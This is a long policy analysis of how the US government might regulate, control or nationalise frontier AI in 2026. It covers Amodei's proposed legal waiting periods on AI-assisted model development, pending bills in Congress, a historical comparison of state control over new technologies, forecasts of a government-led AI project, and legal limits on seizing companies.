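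At the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned the proposal into an outline for legislation. The law would require companies to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and host the evaluators. It would also set speed limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models do much of the work of building their successors. The danger is that an unnoticed flaw in one model could pass into the next before people have had time to look for it. Parekh's *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026) reports that companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build another.

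Amodei does not want a pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and companies can build it safely. So he uses the race to argue against stopping, but he accepts some loss of speed and relies on chip controls to keep China behind. A legally required wait would apply to all American developers at once, so it would not depend on any company voluntarily giving up a lead.

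It does not answer the objection that China would keep going. A wait of two or three months would use up much of the American lead, and the delays could add up if every generation of models had to wait. But a wait before one kind of use would not stop a company's other research, and leading American companies might be able to move much faster than their Chinese rivals once AI does more of the work. Nobody outside the companies can yet measure either effect.

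Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company gets the government to write rules that protect it from competition. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative magazine National Review, Terry (2026) likewise presented the plan as Amodei asking the government to impose his rules on all his competitors, and reported a chilly reception outside Anthropic. The charge is plausible because audits and resident evaluators cost a small laboratory about as much as they cost a large one, and Anthropic already had the staff and the practice.

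Some evidence counts against regulatory capture as a motive. Anthropic acted first on its own, delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve the next, though this is far shorter than the wait Amodei wants the law to require. A company might choose a short wait for itself and ask for a longer one for everybody because it feared losing ground to rivals, or because it wanted to look responsible while giving up little. Applying the strictest duties only to the few developers at the frontier would reduce the risk of capture by sparing small firms the cost.

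The risk of regulatory capture is also a poor reason to prefer the existing arrangement to legislation. Under the White House framework, a few large companies discussed unpublished rules with officials, and smaller laboratories could not object to terms they had not seen, whereas a bill in Congress would at least be public.

The other main dispute was over China. Amodei and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, already opposed over chip sales, also disagreed about models that anyone can download. Huang was due to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, after private briefings with two House committees, according to *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026).

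### Congress in December 2026

At the start of December, Congress had still not passed a law on frontier AI, though several bills were pending. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require developers to disclose more about their most advanced systems and submit them to independent audits and security tests, while the AI Incident Reporting Act would make the Commerce Department tell congressional leaders about serious incidents, according to Tech Policy Press. Conner described two more, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with dangerous models. He wanted any power to restrict a model to be temporary, with public disclosure, court review and a right for Congress to overrule the president.

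OpenAI had offered its own framework in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write the main requirements of California's SB 53 and similar measures in New York and Illinois into federal law and then override the states. The framework would also strengthen CAISI. In 2025 OpenAI had asked for relief from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation, but it was now willing to accept the content of some of those laws if only the federal government enforced them.

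The midterm elections in November gave Democrats control of both houses from January 2027. Preemption was likely to be the hardest question for them. A federal law could set minimum requirements and let states demand more, or it could override stricter state rules. Until Congress chose, the president's power over releases rested on a voluntary framework that few people had read and an export control theory that no court had approved.

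## What separated the outcomes

The table compares the cases up to the end of 2025 to find what, besides fear of a rival, might explain their different outcomes. Proposals that arose from the same rivalry have separate rows. The fourth column shows who owned the working technology, or the nearest thing to it, when the argument began.

| Case | Rival | What advocates said was holding the country back | Owner of the technology | Main buyers | What the government enacted |
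|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1946 | Soviet Union | Secrets might leak | US government | Armed forces | State monopoly |
| Atomic power, 1954 | Soviet Union | Laws against private reactors and sharing knowledge | US government | Utilities, in prospect | Private reactors under licence |
| Atomic power, 1956 | Soviet Union, Britain | Private firms were too slow | US government, a few firms | Utilities, at a loss | No government reactor programme; public accident cover in 1957 |
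| US computers, 1946–69 | Soviet Union | The armed forces lacked machines they needed | Universities, agencies and firms | Armed forces, then businesses | Procurement and research contracts |
| Space exploration, 1958 | Soviet Union | There was no civilian space agency | US armed forces | Government | Public agency |
| Communications satellites, 1962 | Soviet Union | There was no national policy, and AT&T might dominate | Private firms; government owned the rockets | Telephone carriers | Chartered company |
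| French computers, 1966–82 | United States | French firms were small and short of money | Private firms | Businesses, public bodies | Subsidy and favoured orders; nationalisation in 1982 |
| British computers, 1968 | United States | British firms were too small | Private firms | Businesses, public bodies | Research grant and equity stake |
| British chips, 1978 | United States, Japan | No British firm made mass-market chips | Foreign firms | Electronics makers | State-founded company, sold in 1984 |
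| US chips and computers, 1983–91 | Japan | Too little research, dumping, antitrust law | Private firms | Mostly civilian | Subsidy, looser antitrust rules, trade agreement |
| Satellite exports, 1998 | China | Rocket knowledge was leaking | Private firms | Commercial operators | Export controls |
| 5G network, 2018 | China | Carriers divided the spectrum and got it slowly | Private carriers | The public | No government network |
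| 5G small cells, 2018 | China | City fees and delays | Private carriers | The public | Federal limits on cities |
| Chip factories, 2022 | China | Factories had moved to Asia | Private firms | Mostly civilian | Grants and tax credits |
| Chip exports, 2022 | China | American technology was leaking | Private firms | Mostly civilian | Export controls |
| Intel, 2025 | China | The leading American manufacturer was failing | Private shareholders | Mostly civilian | Equity stake |
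| Frontier AI, 2023 | China | Government knew too little about its own companies | Private firms | Businesses, consumers | Reporting duties |
| Frontier AI, 2025 | China | Rules at home | Private firms | Businesses, consumers | Repeal of those duties; Congress refused to block state laws |

The cases are few and hand-picked. In nearly all of them somebody prominently invoked a rival, so they offer little comparison with governments that made the same choices without talk of a race. Failed proposals are probably underrepresented, because an idea nobody took up leaves little record. Earlier cases also influenced later ones. Spalding cited Kennedy's space programme, for example, and the lawmakers who wrote the CHIPS Act knew about SEMATECH.

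With this many explanations and so few cases, almost any explanation will fit some of the rows. A clear exception is more informative because it refutes a rule that is supposed to hold everywhere. Pairs of cases that differ in only a few respects are also useful.

### What advocates blamed

Advocates usually asked for policies that matched what they blamed for their country's weakness. People who feared leaks asked for secrecy or export controls, and people who thought companies lacked money asked for grants. Mobile carriers and AI companies blamed rules and asked for fewer of them. In Britain in 1968 and the United States in 2025, officials who feared for a national company had the government buy shares in it.

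Part of the match between diagnosis and remedy is trivial, because hardly anyone proposes a remedy that contradicts their own diagnosis. Advocates can also choose a diagnosis to suit a remedy they already want, as OpenAI's 2025 requests to the government suggest.

The diagnosis is a poorer guide to whether a government agreed. Complaints about slow or divided private firms failed to win government reactors in 1956 or a government 5G network in 2018, but a similar complaint in Britain led to Inmos. Blaming rules worked for the carriers but failed for the AI companies that wanted Congress to block state laws. Supporters of the 1990 investment in Gazelle, a small American chip company, warned that a Japanese buyer might take it over, and the Pentagon removed the official responsible for the investment.

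Warnings about leaks had the best record, since they led to binding controls in 1946, 1998 and 2022. One reason may be that officials can find and count physical objects. Vermeer (2024) compared the governance of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND report, and concluded that effective governance has mostly concentrated on physical assets because knowledge and other intangible things are much harder to control. Fissile material and advanced chips fit this pattern well. The satellite case fits less well, because the scandal was about advice that engineers gave to China, while the law that followed restricted satellites and their parts.

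The two 5G proposals come closest to a controlled comparison because they shared a technology, a rival, an administration and a year. Spalding blamed the way private carriers obtained and divided spectrum, while the FCC blamed cities, and only the FCC's remedy took effect. But that remedy also pleased the carriers, cost the Treasury nothing and needed no vote in Congress, so it is unclear how much the diagnosis mattered.

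### Owners, customers and lobbyists

In the American cases, the government never took over a working technology that private companies already owned. It kept a monopoly on the bomb and created an agency for space exploration, but it already owned the bomb plants and the rockets.

But government ownership did not have to last. Congress opened reactors to private owners in 1954, and in 1962 it gave satellite communications to a private company, even though only the government could launch a satellite. A willing investor, such as AT&T in satellites, may therefore matter as much as an existing owner.

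Private ownership gave companies less protection from state control outside the United States. The French government nationalised Bull, and the British government bought a stake in ICL. Intel is a partial American exception, because the US government took a stake in the company, though only a minority one with little independent voting power.

Products that only the armed forces wanted did not always end up in public hands. The atomic monopoly was public, but IBM built the computers for the SAGE air-defence system as a private manufacturer, even though the Air Force was the only customer. A civilian market did not guarantee private investment either. Reactor companies asked for public help with a business that was not yet profitable.

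The balance between military and civilian buyers had more effect on which tools could work. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) point out in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* that early Cold War military research often produced technology that companies later sold to civilians, whereas now technology more often moves from civilian to military use. They note that a new iPhone may use 3-nanometre chips, while the latest American stealth fighter has systems with 90-nanometre chips from about twenty years ago. A smaller number means a more advanced manufacturing process. Defence orders could therefore do more for computer makers in the 1950s than for chip makers in the 1980s.

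Organised companies usually got their way on ownership and public money. Utilities and coal interests helped defeat the government reactors, and the carriers' trade association opposed Spalding's network within a day. Chip makers won a subsidy and a trade agreement with Japan, although the agreement raised costs for American computer makers. Companies did worse against controls on foreign sales. Satellite makers lost in 1998, and Nvidia lost in 2022 and 2023 before it won permission to sell to China in 2025. Large technology companies also failed to get the ban on state AI laws.

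Private ownership, a civilian market and strong lobbying usually went together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The carriers had all three in 2018, as did the satellite makers in 1998, but the satellite makers still lost. This suggests that these advantages protect a company better from state ownership than from export limits.

Companies' power can also be a reason for a government to control them. Weymouth, in *Digital Disintegration*, argues that political elites use export controls and bans on foreign platforms partly in response to the power a few firms hold over the materials and services that AI requires. The chip controls of 2022 are consistent with this, since they restricted Nvidia as well as its Chinese customers. The Intel deal does not fit this argument, because the government bought a stake in the company when it was weak.

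### Leads, lags and shocks

A country can withhold a technology only if others depend on that country for it. The United States could therefore respond to rivals with secrecy in 1946 and export controls in 2022, while Britain and France had no computer technology that IBM needed. Countries that were behind usually paid to catch up. France subsidised CII, Britain founded Inmos, and Congress funded NASA and SEMATECH.

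Leading in a technology does not determine what a government will do with it at home. The United States led in atomic weapons in 1946 and in communications satellites in 1962, and chose a government monopoly for the first and a private company for the second. It led in AI both in 2023, when Biden imposed reporting duties, and in 2025, when Trump removed them. People also disagree about who is ahead, as Gore and Strauss did over reactors in 1956, and may choose the measure that favours their policy.

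Sudden shocks sped up decisions. Congress created NASA less than a year after Sputnik, and the shortage of chips at American car factories helped the CHIPS Act pass. Bradford and colleagues note that the United States has usually reorganised its government for security after emergencies, creating a unified Defense Department after the Second World War and the Department of Homeland Security after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In early 2025 they saw no comparable urgency over China, because its rise had been gradual.

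Shocks did not determine who would own the technology. Soviet space successes between 1957 and 1961 led to both a public agency for the Moon landing and a private company for satellite telephone calls. Some large changes followed no obvious shock, including the formation of ICL, the FCC's small-cell order and the repeal of Biden's AI reporting requirements.

Mark Zachary Taylor's *The Politics of Innovation* (2016) offers a more general theory of why foreign danger matters. New technology harms some groups at home, and they use politics to slow it down. According to Georgia Tech, where Taylor was an associate professor, his theory of "creative insecurity" predicts more innovation in countries where external military or economic threats outweigh domestic tensions. Innovation helps a country make its own weapons or earn the foreign currency to buy what it needs.

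Taylor (2018) compared national innovation rates between 1975 and 1995 with the severity of countries' military disputes, on a scale from no military action through threats and displays of force to war. Countries facing greater threats tended to innovate more. Threats may have caused the innovation, but the correlation could also arise if rich countries with large armed forces both innovate more and get into more disputes.

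Taylor's theory is about how much a country innovates, not who owns the results, so it can explain only part of the table. It suggests why American computer makers had to accept expensive memory chips in 1986 and why cities lost income from 5G equipment in 2018. In both cases officials gave a foreign rival more weight than a domestic group's losses. The theory explains 1956 less well, when utilities and coal interests helped block the reactor bill at the height of the Cold War.

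### American distrust of the state

The pattern in the American cases resembles the one Friedberg (2000), in *In the Shadow of the Garrison State*, found in Cold War defence policy. Wars had forced European kingdoms to build strong states, since armies needed taxes, conscripts and officials. The United States had no serious military threat nearby for most of its first century and a half, and its founders were partly reacting against European concentrations of power. The Cold War created pressure for a stronger central state, but Americans had long distrusted government, an attitude Friedberg calls anti-statism.

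He studied how the government obtained money, soldiers, weapons, military research and support for defence-related industries between 1945 and about 1961. In each area he looked for alternatives that had significant support and a real chance of adoption, and asked why they lost. All the main alternatives would have required a more powerful and intrusive state. According to the Claremont Review of Books, these included central planning of industry, public production of weapons and a centralised government role in developing technology.

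Friedberg gives most weight to institutions and ideology. The division of power between the president and Congress made it hard to set up strong central bodies. Ideology weakened anyone whom opponents could call a statist, "fairly or not", and restrained senior officials who might have been expected to want more power. One was Edward Welsh, who preferred private ownership when he drafted the satellite bill.

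Weapons provide some of the best evidence, because public ownership would have been easiest to defend there. Washington Examiner's *Fortress America*, a review of the book by the historian Victor Davis Hanson, reports that the government bought a much larger share of its weapons from private suppliers during the Cold War than ever before. It repeatedly chose private designs over those of its own arsenals, as with the M-16 rifle, and government shipyards gradually built less of the fleet. A 1920 law, still in force, requires the Army to have its supplies made in government factories wherever this is economical. Yet private companies make the great bulk of the Army's equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Arsenal Act*.

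Hanson also raises the objection that a firm living on government research contracts and subsidised sales abroad may be private only in name. This applied more to General Electric's work at Hanford than to IBM's on SAGE. The Claremont Review of Books contrasts Friedberg's work with that of the historian Michael Hogan, who emphasises how much the Cold War state grew, along with its taxes, deficits and military influence over civilian life. The two accounts are partly compatible, because Friedberg accepts that the state was larger in 1950 than in 1930 but claims that it remained much smaller than many influential people thought it had to be.

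Another possible explanation for the restraint is nuclear weapons, which the political scientist Stephen Krasner suggested let a country with a weak government field a formidable military force. Friedberg answers that several more demanding strategies had strong supporters in Washington, and that the Soviet Union had the same weapons but organised itself very differently. The British and French computer cases support this reasoning, since the same technology led to different kinds of ownership there and in the United States.

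When the rival was a communist country, opponents of public ownership could also argue, as Lilienthal and Hennessey did, that it would make America resemble the enemy. The argument would have made little sense in France, whose main rival in computers was a private American company.

The American exceptions came at the start and end of the period. In 1946 some of the most conservative members of Congress championed the government monopoly on atomic energy, evidently because they feared losing the secret of the bomb more than they feared big government. In 2025 the president wanted the Intel shares. If self-restraint by senior officials helped hold the state back, a president who lacks it removes part of the obstacle, even if the country's institutions stay the same.

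### Public goals in private companies

Linda Weiss, in *America Inc.?* (2014), agrees that Americans distrust state control but describes a different result. She argues that federal agencies learned to pursue public aims through private firms because the country valued technological superiority but would not accept a command economy. These agencies include the Pentagon and the CIA, but also the National Institutes of Health and the Small Business Administration. Weiss calls them collectively the national security state, and calls their dealings with industry "governed interdependence".

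Weiss's examples include ordinary contracts, such as SAGE, and companies that mix public and private money. The CIA is the main funder of In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investment firm that backed the software behind Google Earth. Agencies also encourage companies to develop commercial products that the government can later buy off the shelf, which is cheaper than funding a special military version. According to Weiss, appeals to national security and fear of Japan helped overcome conservative objections to industrial policy in the 1970s and 1980s.

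Weiss's account explains SEMATECH and COMSAT, private bodies with public purposes, better than Friedberg's does. It also makes the Intel deal look less like a sudden break. DARPA had the power to invest in companies by 1990, and public investors had held interests in small technology firms for years. But the state she describes usually worked quietly and through specialists, whereas the president announced the Intel deal himself.

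AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024), a collection of essays by critics of the technology industry, finds similar mixtures in AI policy. In the American pilot of a public computing service for AI researchers, AI companies donate resources to a marketplace that the National Science Foundation hosts. The institute argues that even public projects tend to send money back to private firms, because those firms hold most of the expertise and equipment. It also observes that governments often combine support for an industry with weak regulation of it. Looser rules and public money often appear together in the table too. Congress relaxed antitrust law for joint research in 1984 and three years later funded SEMATECH, which helped many of the same companies.

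### Who has to agree

Bradford and colleagues attribute differences in how the United States, China and the European Union compete over chips mainly to domestic law and politics. All three use subsidies, export controls and limits on foreign investment, but in different proportions. American presidents can restrict trade quickly because Congress has given them broad powers to do so, but subsidies require Congress to approve the money, and its members bargain over where it goes. China's leaders face few such obstacles, and Eric Schmidt has said that China "has a CHIPS Act every year". In the European Union, national governments keep most security powers, so Washington had to persuade only the Netherlands to limit exports of Dutch chipmaking machines.

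Restrictions on American investment in Chinese technology had wide support in both Congress and the executive branch, but the president could act alone. Congress had not agreed on a law, so in August 2023 Biden ordered restrictions under a 1977 emergency powers act.

This explanation fits much of the table. Government reactors needed approval from the House, which voted them down, and the ban on state AI laws needed approval from the Senate, which rejected it by a much wider margin. The FCC needed only the votes of its own commissioners to limit city fees. The chip controls of 2022 and the repeal of Biden's AI order were executive acts. In Britain and France, a governing party with a majority could create or nationalise a company more easily than an American president could, which helps to explain why ownership there changed with the party in power.

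The need for a congressional vote explains the early cases less well. Congress created the atomic monopoly and NASA by law, and in 1998 it passed satellite controls that took power away from the president. Needing a vote makes a proposal harder to enact, but its content still matters.

Events in the months after Bradford and colleagues wrote also tested their forecasts. They expected corporate lobbying to soften the controls on sales to China, and in July 2025 the administration let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip. They also expected free-market beliefs to restrain industrial policy, and wrote that American subsidies encouraged competition instead of supporting national champions. But in August 2025 the government became Intel's largest shareholder. They thought Congress might cut back the chip subsidies, but in 2025 it made the tax credit for chip factories more generous.

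They had called Trump's agenda "a major wildcard" and were forecasting over a longer period, so one year does not settle the question. Still, the Intel deal supports their account of institutions better than their account of ideology. Trump did not have to ask Congress to fund the shares because it had already approved the money for grants. His administration also did not share the belief in free markets that had restrained earlier ones.

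### How much the framing did

Most of these outcomes might have occurred without any talk of a race, because governments may simply have been responding to real threats. Realist scholars, who explain state behavior by power and security, take this view of the chip controls. Bradford and colleagues think it is broadly right about why Washington and Beijing act but cannot explain which tools each of them uses. SAGE fits the realist view well, since the Air Force paid for it in response to Soviet bombers that could reach American cities.

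Other policies had origins apart from the rivalry, such as the nationalisation of Bull, which was part of a wider Socialist programme, and the American wish to free AI companies from rules. In these cases officials or parties probably used the rival to justify publicly what they already wanted. Lobbying is a third explanation, and it would also produce race framing, since a company that wants a subsidy has good reason to mention a foreign competitor.

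Race framing explains an outcome least when both sides used it, as they did in the disputes over atomic power in 1954, the 5G network in 2018 and the ban on state AI laws in 2025. The framing could raise the stakes in such disputes, but other factors must have determined who won.

Race framing probably had more influence on how much governments spent and how soon. The clearest evidence is DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative. Its officials invoked a Japanese threat they privately doubted, and that argument did more than any other to win them a research budget from Congress.

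## What the record implies for frontier AI

In the earlier cases, certain conditions tended to accompany particular forms of state control. The table applies those conditions to frontier AI at the end of 2026.

| Condition | Frontier AI at the end of 2026 | What usually accompanied it |
|---|---|---|
| What people blame | Officials fear that chips and hacking tools will reach China; many companies blame state laws | Export control for leaks; preemption or deregulation for rules |
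| Owner | Private firms | In the American cases, no takeover |
| Buyers | Mostly businesses and consumers | Subsidy or deregulation more than procurement |
| Lobbying | Rich companies that disagree about safety rules | Protection from state ownership, less from export limits |
| Position against the rival | Some months ahead | Secrecy or export control |
| Recent shock | A model that can find and exploit software flaws | Faster decisions of any kind |
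| Who must agree | The president alone for export rules and contracts; Congress for new money and laws | Orders, licences and deals with single companies |
| Leaders' view of ownership | A president who likes owning shares | Equity stake |

Overall, the conditions favour leaving AI companies in private hands while limiting what they may sell and release. The Trump administration did roughly this in 2026. This match is weaker evidence for the conditions than it seems, because some of them were drawn from the chip and AI cases of 2022 to 2025.

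The conditions also conflict. Fear of leaks points to export control, but export control works better for goods that officials can count than for software. A thief can copy a model's weights as a computer file, and anyone can download Chinese models that are only months behind the best American ones. The record therefore supports export control much more strongly for AI hardware than for models.

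A lead over China also gives American companies technology that they can sell there and Washington can withhold. Satellite makers lost the argument for such sales in 1998. Nvidia lost it in 2022 but later won permission to sell in return for a fee, so limits on AI exports may also be negotiable.

The president's enthusiasm for government shareholdings conflicts with almost everything else in the table. Intel accepted the government as a shareholder because it needed the grants it had been promised. Frontier AI companies can still raise money privately, so the government has less to offer them. Harrell (2025), in *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*, finds that since the 1950s Washington has typically taken stakes only in temporary bailouts, such as those of the bank Continental Illinois in 1984 and General Motors after the 2008 financial crisis. There is therefore more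 precedent for public ownership of an AI company after a financial collapse than for public ownership out of fear of China.

### How often the government has controlled new technology

Past innovations give a rough idea of how often the US government has controlled an important technology. Bill Anderson-Samways, an AI policy researcher, compiled a list of cases from 1886 to 2023, including the computer and the first synthetic virus. Another researcher used 27.5 of these cases and counted a technology as government-controlled if the US government could make at least half of the important decisions about developing and deploying it. The total is fractional because several bodies developed some of the technologies together.

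| Group | Innovations | Controlled by the US government | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% |
| War or cold war | 15.5 | 5.37 | 35% |
| Peace | 12 | 2.33 | 19% |
| Expensive projects | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Cheaper projects | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% |

A project counted as expensive if its share of the economy at the time would equal more than $1 billion today. Frontier AI is expensive, and relations with China somewhat resemble a cold war, so adjusting for each raises the estimate slightly. Counting each expensive project three times gives 13.7 out of 43.5, or about 31 per cent. Assuming ten years of cold war with China, followed by peace in 70 per cent of later years, gives 30 per cent.

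These differences depend on very few cases. If one expensive project had had the opposite outcome, the share for expensive projects would be 2 out of 8, or 25 per cent, almost the same as for cheaper ones. Reclassifying one wartime case as private and one peacetime case as governmental would make the wartime and peacetime rates both 28 per cent.

The published objections are about such classifications. One critic noted that the aeroplane counted as private because the Wright brothers had no government ties, although Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman worked for the government in the Second World War. The decoding of the human genome also counted as private, although the government started, directed and largely funded the Human Genome Project. The list also mixed whole fields, such as nanotechnology, with single laboratory results. The critic added that AI would already count as private by the standard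 used for the aeroplane, because its inventors worked with little government involvement.

The researcher replied that the labels were approximations that should be reasonable on average, and that nobody knows which stage of AI development will matter most. This is a fair defence of a rough estimate, but it means the 28 per cent reflects who made the first breakthrough in some cases and who developed the technology at scale in others.

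### The 2025 forecasting workshop

For *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney (2025) asked 11 people for a forecast. Six were professional forecasters, and five were experts on American AI policy with experience at places such as the Defense Department, the CIA and two major AI companies.

Participants estimated the chance that a government-led project would build the first AI system to make leading research teams ten times as fast at improving AI algorithms. They had to assume that somebody would build such a system in the United States by the end of 2035. In principle, one could test a system by giving some teams ten weeks without recent AI and others one week with it, then asking judges to compare the results without knowing which was which.

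Under the strict definition of a government-led project, the government had to decide when to start and stop developing the system and acquire the finished model to use as it chose. A company's training run would not qualify just because the president received daily reports on it and could halt it. A law that made companies hand over copies of militarily important models would not be enough either.

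Participants made their own forecasts, read one another's reasons under pseudonyms, looked at historical data, discussed their disagreements and then revised their numbers. The average forecast for a government project was 34 per cent, with policy experts at 40 per cent and forecasters at 28. Participants also gave a range that they were 90 per cent confident would contain an ideally informed forecaster's answer. The average range was 11 to 61 per cent.

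The most likely form, at 14 per cent, was a consortium in which the government coordinated two or more laboratories. Four participants thought the government would not want to choose a winner among competing companies. A voluntary contract with one company came next, at 9 per cent. Participants gave 4 per cent to a government laboratory doing all the work, because such laboratories are far behind in computing power and talent. They gave another 4 per cent to the government taking over a company's project midway, and 3 per cent to the government legally compelling a private company.

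The 4 per cent excludes the purchase of an AI company after its model is finished, so it is not an estimate of the chance that the government will ever nationalise one. A company bought by the government before starting its final project would have counted as a government laboratory. Three workshop participants thought the government was more likely to acquire a system that already existed.

The historical data covered 35 American innovations in five overlapping classes. The government led 78 per cent of megaprojects, 63 per cent of ambitious scientific technologies, 57 per cent of technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses, 40 per cent of general-purpose technologies and 23 per cent of past AI developments. None involved nationalisation. A model that weighted the classes equally gave a 59 per cent probability of a government-led project, with a range of 21 to 88 per cent.

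The earlier count used many of the same cases and reached 28 per cent. The workshop's organisers added megaprojects, most of which governments run, and left out innovations that were not purely American. This choice of comparison cases changed the result more than any adjustment for war or cost did. AI is a megaproject, a general-purpose technology and the latest in a line of mostly private AI developments, so history supports almost any forecast between a quarter and three-quarters.

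The participants did not rely heavily on the data either. Eight of the 11 raised their forecasts after seeing it, but their initial estimates still closely predicted their final ones. Anderson-Samways and Delaney acknowledge that there is little evidence on how accurate such methods are over many years. Forecasters on the site Metaculus put the chance that a government project would develop transformative AI at only 13 per cent, though that question was worded differently.

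### Changes since the workshop

Some of the participants' reasons have become less convincing. Three participants thought the political climate would not support nationalisation. In June 2026 Trump told reporters that a public "partnership" with the AI companies "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). By October the journalist Spencer Ackerman was calling for full nationalisation, arguing that a weapon of mass destruction "can't be left in the hands of oligarchs" (Ackerman 2026, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*).

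Opposition to state control remains strong. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), observes that every major technological revolution has prompted calls for central control or public ownership. Such calls are common, but Congress has sometimes agreed to them, as it did when it created the government's atomic monopoly in 1946.

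Compulsion also looks more likely than 3 per cent. Within about a year, the Pentagon had threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, and the Commerce Department had forced the company to withdraw two models. But neither action would have met the workshop's definition, because the government restricted who could use a finished product and did not decide when training began or ended.

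Other changes make a government-led project less likely. Four participants argued that if AI advanced quickly, a slow-moving government would not have time to organise one. By late 2026 Amodei was already asking Congress to regulate AI that helps build its successors. Officials were also focusing on hacking, which supports one participant's suspicion that a system good at AI research might not attract officials' attention.

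The largest new federal programme, the Genesis Mission, is also quite different from the project the forecasters had in mind. It gives research grants for applying AI to science, in fields such as nuclear energy and new materials, and does not aim to build a frontier model. Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), a Chinese article on the launch, reports that officials compared the programme's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The government committed more than $5 billion and in July 2026 chose the first 278 projects from over 5,000 applications. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87 and companies 19.

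On balance, the government is more likely to own part of an AI company than it was at the time of the workshop, but it may be no more likely to run the project that builds the most advanced system.

### Proposals for a Manhattan Project

In his 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would take over the most advanced AI research by 2027 or 2028. He expected a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, because AI would be too important militarily for start-ups to control. That November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*).

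The commission asked Congress for long-term contracting authority and money for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, along with the highest priority rating for their supplies. It did not propose nationalising the laboratories. The arrangement would have been closer to how the Air Force paid IBM for SAGE than to the Atomic Energy Act.

The strongest practical argument for more government involvement is security. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, concluded that without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined foreign state from stealing model weights. A single project could also pause if tests revealed a danger, whereas a company that paused would lose ground to its competitors. But a government determined to beat China might not pause either. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore recommends that any such project have an expert board with legal power to refuse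 new training runs.

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, object that the bomb had one use, while AGI would be a general-purpose technology. They expect the country that applies AI most widely to gain more than the country that invents it. Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, so the objection comes from someone familiar with military uses of AI. They also warn that a secret military programme would damage public trust and provoke a race in large construction projects, at which China excels. China planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035 and was adding electricity generation five times as fast as the United States. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, likewise argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

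Chessen and Martell prefer the Apollo programme as a model. They want public, civilian spending on research, safety, energy, data and education. Yet Apollo, like the Manhattan Project, has a weakness as a precedent for AI, because no private company was trying to reach the Moon. Communications satellites did have a private investor ready to pay, as AI does, and Congress chose to have a chartered company run them.

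The disagreement depends largely on whether a powerful model is itself a weapon or an ingredient in one. Armed forces depend on steel, electricity and jet engines without owning the industries that make them, and they keep the final steps secret, such as the design of a particular bomber. If models need a lot of military data and extra software before they are useful in war, the government can protect those additions and buy the models. Claude Mythos, the hacking model that alarmed officials in 2026, is evidence that a model can itself be a weapon, because it could find and exploit software flaws without a secret military component. But Anthropic found that cheaper models could reproduce the exploit that led to the June order, which suggests that one government project could not keep such abilities to itself for long.

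### Soft nationalisation

Cheng and Katzke, whose 2024 analysis Anderson-Samways and Delaney discuss, expected the government to increase its control in steps. They argued that as security fears grew, officials could choose from many lesser powers, which would probably be enough in combination, and would take over companies only as a last resort. In their view, full nationalisation would remove the competition that had produced the American lead, and some of the world's largest companies would fiercely resist it.

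Their list of possible powers fits later events well. It ran from reporting duties and limits on foreign customers to government influence over the choice of executives. Officials used limits on foreign customers against Anthropic, and in 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive resign. By the end of 2026, the government had not required approval for training runs or placed its own directors on the boards of AI companies.

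The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* concludes that the United States is "already moving along the soft-nationalization path", starting with Biden's 2023 reporting duties. But Trump repealed those duties in 2025, a year before his administration went further. The government can therefore reverse direction, particularly when it acts by executive order. Cheng and Katzke expected the government to avoid measures that held back American research, yet the 2026 controls delayed American releases in the name of security. Their account is better at predicting which tools officials will choose than whether control will keep growing. It is also hard to disprove, since almost any new regulation can count as a step toward soft nationalization.

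Governments can prepare for greater control without taking it immediately. A 2026 RAND paper, summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, advises the United States to spend money now to keep its options open. Its proposals include better information about who has computing power, technology to verify international agreements, and emergency plans. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which has itself asked for outside testing. Still, the advice fits the numerical evidence, which does not justify planning for only one outcome.

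### Legal limits on seizure

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The government argued that the owners would suffer no irreparable harm because they could seek compensation in court. The Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given the president the power to order it. The Defense Production Act allowed the government to requisition property under certain conditions, but Truman had not met them, and Congress let this requisition authority expire in 1953.

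A president who seized an AI company by citing a race with China would face the same obstacle Truman did, and with a weaker emergency, because Truman was fighting a war. Congress could remove the obstacle by passing a law, or a court could by reading an existing law broadly, but the Defense Production Act is a poor candidate for such a reading. The act is reputed to let the government "nationalize" industry, but its text grants much less power than that. CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* traces this reputation partly to debates about COVID-19.

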